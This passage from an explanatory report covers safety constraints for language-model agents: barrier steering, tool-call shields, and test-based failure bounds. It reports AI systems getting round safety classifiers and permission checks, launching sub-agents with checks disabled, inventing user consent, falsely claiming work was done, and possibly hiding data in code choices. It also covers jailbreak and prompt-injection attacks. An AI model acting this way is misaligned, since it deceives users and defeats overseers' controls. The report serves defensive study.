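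If the policy commands a descent of 50 cm per second at a height of 4 cm, the filter substitutes 6 cm per second, the nearest permitted speed. Even at the fastest permitted descent, the margin only shrinks to about 37% of its size every half second and never reaches zero. The example assumes the arm can change speed instantly. If the arm needs time to brake, the engineer has to include the braking distance in *b*.

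### Steering a model's internal states

Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. This state moves to a new point with every new token. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats this movement like that of the mallet. Its method, BarrierSteer, keeps the state in a region that corresponds to safe text.

Nobody can write down a rule for which of a model's hidden states are safe, so researchers learn one from examples. They collect hidden states while the model gives safe and harmful answers, then train small neural networks to act as a barrier, giving positive values to safe states and negative values to harmful ones. They label every token of a harmful answer as harmful, even an innocent opening, which may help the barrier react before the harmful part.

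When the state falls outside the region, BarrierSteer shifts it by the smallest amount that satisfies the barrier condition. For one barrier, with *v* for the model's own movement since the previous token, the corrected state is

$$h' = h+\frac{\max\big(0,\,-\nabla b\cdot v-\alpha b\big)}{\lVert\nabla b\rVert^{2}}\,\nabla b.$$

The gradient ∇*b* points in the direction in which *b* rises fastest. If the model is already moving back towards safety quickly enough, the maximum is zero and the filter changes nothing.

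Several barriers, for instance one for violence and one for privacy, can work together through a smooth version of their minimum:

$$B(h)=-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_k e^{-\kappa b_k(h)}.$$

If two barriers have the values 0.5 and 0.1 and κ is 10, *B* is about 0.098. *B* is never greater than the smallest barrier, so every constraint holds whenever *B* is at least zero.

#### Results on harmful requests

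Tran and colleagues tested four small models with requests for harmful content, disguised using nine known attack methods. They also ran a harder test with an adaptive attack, which adjusts itself to the defence.

| Model | Known attacks succeed, before → after | Adaptive attacks succeed, before → after | School maths problems solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
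| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The near-zero rates come from tests that used new harmful requests but the same attack methods as the training data. The adaptive attack, which was not in the training data, still succeeded more than half the time against Gemma. Qwen2's maths score fell by almost half, but other steering methods also lowered it, so this small model may be easy to disturb.

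A larger α corrects states outside the region more strongly. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen2 from 24.8% to 2.7%, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests from 29.4% to 76.9%. The correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method.

#### What the theorem covers

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected movement satisfies the barrier condition if hidden states move in small, smooth steps. They acknowledge that this protects the user only if the learned barrier captures the intended property. For example, if the barrier gives a positive value to a paraphrase of the tax notice, the assistant still leaks even though the theorem holds.

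The condition can also be slow to correct states outside the region. With α at 0.01, it requires a violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so more than half of the violation may remain after 50 tokens. An assistant can disclose an account number in far fewer tokens than that. The steering worked better in the experiments than this calculation suggests, but the experiments measured harmful content, not disclosures to the wrong person.

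### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A barrier function allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error in the barrier could be enough for a violation. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, proposed a filter that enforces a minimum clearance ε. It uses a penalty that grows without limit as the margin *m* falls towards ε:

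$$W(m)=\log\frac{m}{m-\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at a margin of 0.3, 1.10 at 0.15 and 2.40 at 0.11. The filter also has a target clearance, here 0.3, and requires the penalty to fall towards 0.41 whenever the margin is below that target. In the mathematical model, a margin that starts above the target never drops below it if the margin isn't shrinking too fast at the start. A margin that starts between ε and the target never drops below its starting value if it is already growing at a required rate.

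The simulation had only two tokens, represented as points on a circle, and an artificial toxicity score. Over 150 trials, neither the new filter nor an ordinary barrier filter let the state cross the boundary. The median closest approach was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the ordinary one, but the new filter's corrections were about 56 times as strong. In two trials, the new filter also failed to keep the guaranteed clearance, probably because the theorem assumes continuous corrections and the simulation made them in steps.

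Clearance helps against small errors. Under an adversarial disturbance of 0.1, the state crossed the boundary in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. At 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%. Singh and colleagues also show that if the filter's score is never wrong by more than 0.04, a clearance of 0.1 leaves a true margin of at least 0.06. They make no claims about deployed models. Nobody has such a bound on the error for disclosures. A classifier that fails to distinguish "I can confirm that the client owes tax" from "I can't confirm that the client owes tax" may be wrong by more than any practical clearance.

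### Shields for tool calls

Control engineers who add language models to physical systems usually avoid filtering the text. Du and Chan (2026) report in *Large Language Models in the Loop* that the model typically acts as a slow supervisor that sets goals and limits, while a fast controller with its own safety filter moves the machine. The model's errors then reach the machine only through the controller, which engineers can analyse. An office assistant has no such controller, but software can intercept its tool calls.

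A filter for discrete actions of this kind is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, it should interfere only when safety requires it.

The designer writes the constraint in temporal logic and adds a simplified model of the environment. Software treats the two as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and finds every state from which the agent can still satisfy the constraint. The shield then blocks any action that could take the agent out of this set, so it slows a car long before the car reaches a cliff. It does for yes-or-no constraints what the value function does for margins. The guarantee holds only if the simplified model includes everything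 the real environment might do.

### One rule, step by step

Consider the rule that the assistant may not e-mail anyone outside after reading the client's files until the client confirms the recipient. For every outside recipient *r*,

$$\square\big(\mathrm{read}\rightarrow(\neg\,\mathrm{email}(r)\ \mathsf W\ \mathrm{confirmed}(r))\big).$$

The square means "at every moment" and W means "weak until", so the ban on e-mailing *r* lasts until the client confirms *r*, or for ever if that never happens. A shield can enforce the rule by storing only whether the ban currently applies to each recipient.

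| Step | Event | Outside recipients under the ban afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client asks for help with the taxes | none |
| 2 | The assistant opens last year's return | all |
| 3 | It tries to send the return to the impostor, and the shield blocks the call | all |
| 4 | The client confirms the accountant's address but not the impostor's | all except the accountant |
| 5 | The assistant sends the return to the accountant | all except the accountant |
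| 6 | It opens a bank statement | all |
| 7 | It tries to tell the accountant that the return is on its way, and the shield blocks the call | all |

The rule stops the impostor at step 3, but it also blocks a harmless message at step 7. It is too lax at step 5, where the assistant could have attached the doctor's letters because the client had confirmed only the recipient. Confirming each pair of recipient and attachment would prevent this, but the client would have to answer more questions. The designer must also decide what counts as a client file. If every message in the mailbox counts, reading the impostor's own e-mail is enough to trigger the ban.

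Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for such rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response if all the conditions are true. A version of the e-mail rule might be:

```
rule @confirm_outside_email
trigger SendEmail
check
    client_file_read
    !recipient_confirmed
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Here the response is to pause and ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or prompt the model to reconsider. The programmer still has to write the two conditions as ordinary code.

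This logic cannot express some requirements. The survey *SoK* (2026) gives the example of a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling period, which requires counting. A limit on leaks per thousand conversations also requires counting, so a monitor would need a richer language to check it.

### How well shields work

Wang and colleagues report that their rules intercepted more than 90% of unsafe runs by a coding agent. With the rules in place, a robot agent in a simulated household carried out none of the hazardous instructions, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results mainly show that the rule language can express known dangers. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of the risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

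*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a proposed tool call against the agent's whole history. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another. In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised the share of actions that conformed to the rules to 100%, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, because the model often found a permitted way to continue.

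One rule required the agent to identify a customer before showing an order. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) writes such a rule as □(¬auth → ¬access). But the agent in the shop could identify a customer by e-mail address alone, so an impostor who knew the address could see the order without the agent breaking the rule.

#### Telling the agent what to do next

An agent that learns only that a call is forbidden may repeat it until time runs out. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that also suggests a permitted next step. The shield tracks unfinished duties and prevents the agent from ending the task while any remain. After blocking the tax assistant's e-mail, it could suggest asking the client and include a reminder that the accountant still needs an answer. In tests on eight kinds of work, small open models with the shield followed procedures better than proprietary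 models without it.

Three language-model agents translate a company's written manual into temporal logic and test the result against example runs. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests does not prove that the translation covers every requirement. During the task, another model turns tool results into events such as "booking confirmed". The agent's randomness does not affect the guarantee for events that software observes directly, such as a call to the mail tool, but the guarantee for other events is only as reliable as the model that labels them.

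This matters for the confirmation in the e-mail rule. In Anand and colleagues' travel example, unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class. An assistant could likewise invent the client's consent, or an impostor could write that the client had already agreed. The "confirmed" event should therefore come from a button that only the client can press.

#### Checking the rules in advance

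Doshi and colleagues sort the rules for their calendar agent by whether the software always blocks an action, requires it, permits it without asking, or needs the user to confirm it. They modelled the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches all possible sequences of events up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private details when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. With the rules in place, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

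Such a search can reveal that two rules conflict or that a set of rules blocks all useful work. But it covers only sequences up to the chosen length, assumes the data labels are correct, and does not test the software that will enforce the rules.

### The tax return cannot come back

A shield works well for the tax return, since sending it requires a tool call that software can hold until the client confirms. A text reply is harder to protect. Once the impostor has read that the client owes tax, no later action can restore the secret, so a filter has to act before the first revealing sentence leaves the system. For e-mail, the software can hold the whole draft until a monitor has checked it. In a live chat that shows each word as the model writes it, the monitor could be too late, so the software should release only complete, checked replies.

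ReGuard's ability to plan ahead was so useful because a speeding car keeps moving while its driver thinks. An assistant that has revealed nothing can usually still decline to answer, so a value function would add less for disclosures than it does for driving. Most of the difficulty lies in recognising a revealing reply. Planning does matter when one step leads to another, for example if the assistant shares a folder that the client will later add bank statements to, or answers several questions that together identify a person.

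A filter's fallback reply can reveal the secret. Suppose a filter blocks any reply that mentions a tax notice and substitutes "I will have to check with the client". If there is no notice, the assistant's usual reply, "No, everything is in order", passes unchanged. The filter has created Assistant B, whose replies reveal the debt to anyone who knows both versions. To avoid this, the decision to use the fallback must depend on the question and the caller, not on what the mailbox contains. Every unconfirmed caller who asks about taxes should get the same reply, whether or not the client owes anything.

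### The lookup function can wait

Insecure code for looking up customers harms nobody while it is a draft. The agent can paste a name into the query, run an injection test, see the query fail and replace it with a parameterised one. A filter for this task can therefore wait until the agent asks to publish the code, instead of judging every token or steering the model's hidden states. It then runs the tests and an analyser. If the code fails, the fallback is to keep the old version online and return the new one for repair.

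This works only if the agent has no other route to the public service and cannot change the tests. The endpoint without an access check would still pass.

Some of a coding agent's actions take effect immediately. While testing a customer lookup, the agent might delete a real table or send customer records to an outside service. Either a shield needs to check each of these commands before it runs, or the agent needs to work in an isolated test environment with invented customers, where a mistake can't do lasting damage.

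## How much testing would show that a constraint holds?

Developers can run an agent thousands of times in an isolated test environment and count how often it breaks a constraint. Suppose the tax assistant, with all its filters switched on, completes 3,000 simulated conversations without a leak. It may still leak occasionally, since a leak that happens once in 10,000 conversations would probably not appear in 3,000.

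### What a clean test rules out

If the assistant leaks with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others, the probability of *n* conversations without a leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians rule out values of *p* that would make the observed result very unlikely, by convention less than 5%. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

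| Conversations, none with a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single leak in the 3,000 conversations would raise the upper bound on the leak rate to about 0.16%. If the developers then repair the fault, they have a new system and should start counting again. They can also mislead themselves by testing many versions. A version that leaks in 0.1% of conversations has a 5% chance of passing the test without a leak, so if they test fourteen such versions, there is about an even chance that at least one passes.

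The trials also have to be independent. If APPA's 1,320 runs were independent, the lack of a successful attack would give a bound of 0.23%. But if all repetitions of each of its 44 tasks turned out the same way, the test would effectively contain only 44 trials, and the bound would be 6.6%.

The bound applies only to the mix of conversations in the test. If impostors write 1% of the 3,000 conversations, the test covers only 30 such conversations, and the assistant's leak rate against impostors could be as high as 9.5%.

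### When a model judges the transcripts

A million transcripts are too many for people to read, so developers often have a language model judge them. Suppose 0.1% of the transcripts contain a leak, and the judge catches 99% of leaks but flags 1% of the clean transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 transcripts with a leak | 990 | 10 |
| 999,000 clean transcripts | 9,990 | 989,010 |

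Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, or 9%, are real. The judge rarely misclassifies a transcript, but clean transcripts are so common that false alarms outnumber leaks ten to one.

The judge flags 1.098% of all transcripts, eleven times the true leak rate. In principle, a developer can correct for this. If the judge catches a share *s* of the leaks and flags a share *f* of the clean transcripts, the total flagged share *F* satisfies

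$$F=sp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{F-f}{s-f}.$$

If *f* is 1%, this gives the correct leak rate of 0.1%. But if *f* is really 1.05%, the same number of alarms implies a leak rate of only 0.05%. To measure *f* to within 0.05 percentage points, the developer would need about 150,000 transcripts that people had already confirmed as clean.

Having people read the alarms is easier. A test of 3,000 conversations would produce about 33 alarms, 3 of them for real leaks. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find leaks that the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of all leaks, 3,000 conversations with no confirmed leak give an upper bound on the leak rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. They give no bound for a kind of leak that the judge never detects, perhaps a certain style of paraphrase. Developers can estimate what the judge misses by planting leaks. If it catches 300 out of 300,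 it probably misses at most 1% of leaks like the planted ones.

### Random callers and determined ones

Random trials measure an average. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that message *x* produces a leak, and *D* the mix of messages in the test. The test estimates the quantity on the left, but an impostor is looking for the one on the right:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\,[q(x)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_x\,q(x).$$

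Suppose one unusual wording makes the assistant leak every time, and callers like those in the test use it once in ten million conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations has a 0.03% chance of including it. The 0.1% bound on the leak rate is correct for those callers, but an impostor who finds the wording succeeds on every attempt.

An attacker who learns from refusals also violates the assumption that attempts are independent, because the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested leading models with jailbreak prompts. Attacks built from fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that another model rewrote after each refusal, and these usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites. A developer who had run only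 the fixed attacks would have measured a misleadingly low success rate despite the large sample.

### A stated bound for text

Control engineers don't need to know how often each disturbance occurs. A robust certificate has the form

$$\text{for every disturbance } w \text{ with } \lVert w\rVert\le\bar w,\ \text{the system stays in the safe region.}$$

The guarantee on Borquez's filter for a small car, for instance, covers every push of up to 0.03 metres per second but not a push of 0.04.

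It is hard to say what \(\bar w\) should measure for text. A limit of a few changed characters would exclude ordinary rewording, but one loose enough to include rewording would include nearly every message. A limit on added text can work in a narrow case. Kumar et al. (2023) consider an attacker who adds up to a fixed number of tokens to the end of a harmful request. Their filter also checks every version of the message with up to that many final tokens removed. One of those versions is the original request, so the filter catches the altered message if it recognises the original. This doesn't help against the impostor, who writes the whole message and need not start from anything a filter would recognise.

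A more useful bound limits what the attacker can reach instead of what the attacker can write. The impostor can put any text in a message, but can't press the client's confirmation button, change a data label or alter the software. Parameterised queries and information-flow labels give this kind of guarantee. An impostor who talks the client into pressing the button is outside the bound, like the push of 0.04.

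Software can also limit the number of attempts. If even the best-chosen message has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, ten messages have at most a 1% chance. But random testing doesn't establish the 0.1% bound.

### The rates developers report

Developers publish some results of tests in which attackers choose the trials. The figures below are all for prompt injection and come from system cards, the reports Anthropic issues with its models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported those for the two later models.

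| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

If every attempt through the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts, not 200. Attacks therefore seem to succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail on every attempt in others. The two rates for 200 attempts equal 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have contained only 14 scenarios.

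In coding, attacks succeed more often against Opus 4.8 than against the older Opus 4.6. This is more likely because the attacks were stronger than because the model is weaker, and such differences make figures from different tests hard to compare. The risk also depends on whether a rate counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of single attempts on Fable 5 succeed, an attacker with 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, that chance is only 0.41%.

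Rankings also depend on the test. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But it scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the predecessors of the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection, in which the attack is hidden in material the agent reads. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. An impostor who claims to be the accountant relies on that weakness, so a low injection rate is little evidence that the agent would resist one.

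*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect injection in 35 succeeded. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts.

The security company PromptArmor tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. *FrontierBreach* describes the company's benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if the description is right, the absence of successful attacks on earlier benchmarks was due partly to the attacks those benchmarks used, as well as to the model's resistance.

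### A missing configuration file

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant instead collected all of the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords, and exposed some that were in use.

A test designer might never have thought of this trigger, but can now reproduce it by deleting the file in a test environment. Udinmwen also reports that an assistant admitted leaking passwords and access tokens after reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. An agent that doesn't remember earlier warnings can repeat the same mistake, so these ten sessions are weaker evidence than ten independent trials. Investigators should check the admission against logs, since agents in the SEA scam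 tests often claimed to have done things they had not.

Field reports like this don't show how often leaks happen, because nobody knows how many code reviews similar assistants finished without exposing anything, or how many exposures went unnoticed. Ten sessions with leaks would be 1% of 1,000 sessions but 0.0001% of ten million.

A developer that monitors its own use of a model can better estimate how often a constraint fails because it knows the total number of completions. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also caught the model launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 100 per million. The figure includes only the cases that monitoring detected.

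### A flaw among a thousand working programs

The adversary may also be the model itself. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the exploitable search problem, citing Pfau and Irving (2025). This problem arises when a task has many correct solutions and a model with unintended aims chooses one that serves those aims.

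Suppose 1,000 versions of the customer lookup service pass every test, but one has a flaw the tests miss. A model that picked a version at random would deliver the flawed one about once in 1,000 times, but a model that selected for the flaw could deliver it every time and still pass every test.

An agent can also encode a message in its choice among equivalent versions of a function. Picking one of 1,024 versions conveys 10 bits, so two such choices could encode a client's four-digit PIN without any suspicious line of code.

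One proposed defence is to make the model choose at random among acceptable solutions, so that hidden aims can't influence the choice. AISI lists several training methods that might achieve this and says a simple benchmark is needed, but it knew of no earlier work on either. It is uncertain whether current models would use their choice of solution to pursue hidden aims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, but it saw no overtly malicious actions when it monitored internal use.

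### Proof, run-time checks and tests in one argument

Developers already combine several protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's use of alignment training, isolated environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns protections to stages of an agent's work, with formal verification of its plans, permission gates on its actions, and tamper-evident logs throughout. To argue from such a list that an agent is safe, a developer has to state what each protection establishes and which assumptions it depends on.

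For the tax return, a proof could show that the mail tool never sends a file until the client has confirmed that file and that recipient. This would hold for any text the model reads or writes, but it assumes that the mail tool is the only way to send data out and that only the client can confirm. Run-time checks can enforce part of that assumption by blocking other routes, and can log every release for later inspection. Testing has to cover what has no formal description, such as how often clients confirm an impostor's address or how often a free-text reply reveals the return's contents.

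A proof can rule out SQL injection in the customer lookup for every string a visitor might type. A check at publication can ensure that only the proved version goes online. Tests are then most useful for finding requirements that the specification omits, for example by logging in as customer 17 and asking for record 18.

Developers can't always multiply the failure rates of separate protections to get the combined rate. Suppose the assistant's model leaks in 2% of conversations with impostors, and a checker misses 5% of the leaks in a standard collection. If the model's own leaks are like those in the collection, 0.1% of these conversations end in a leak. If the model mostly leaks through paraphrases that the checker misses, the rate could be close to 2%. The developers could find out by running the checker on leaks from this model. At a 2% leak rate, they would need about 15,000 conversations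 with impostors to collect 300 leaks.
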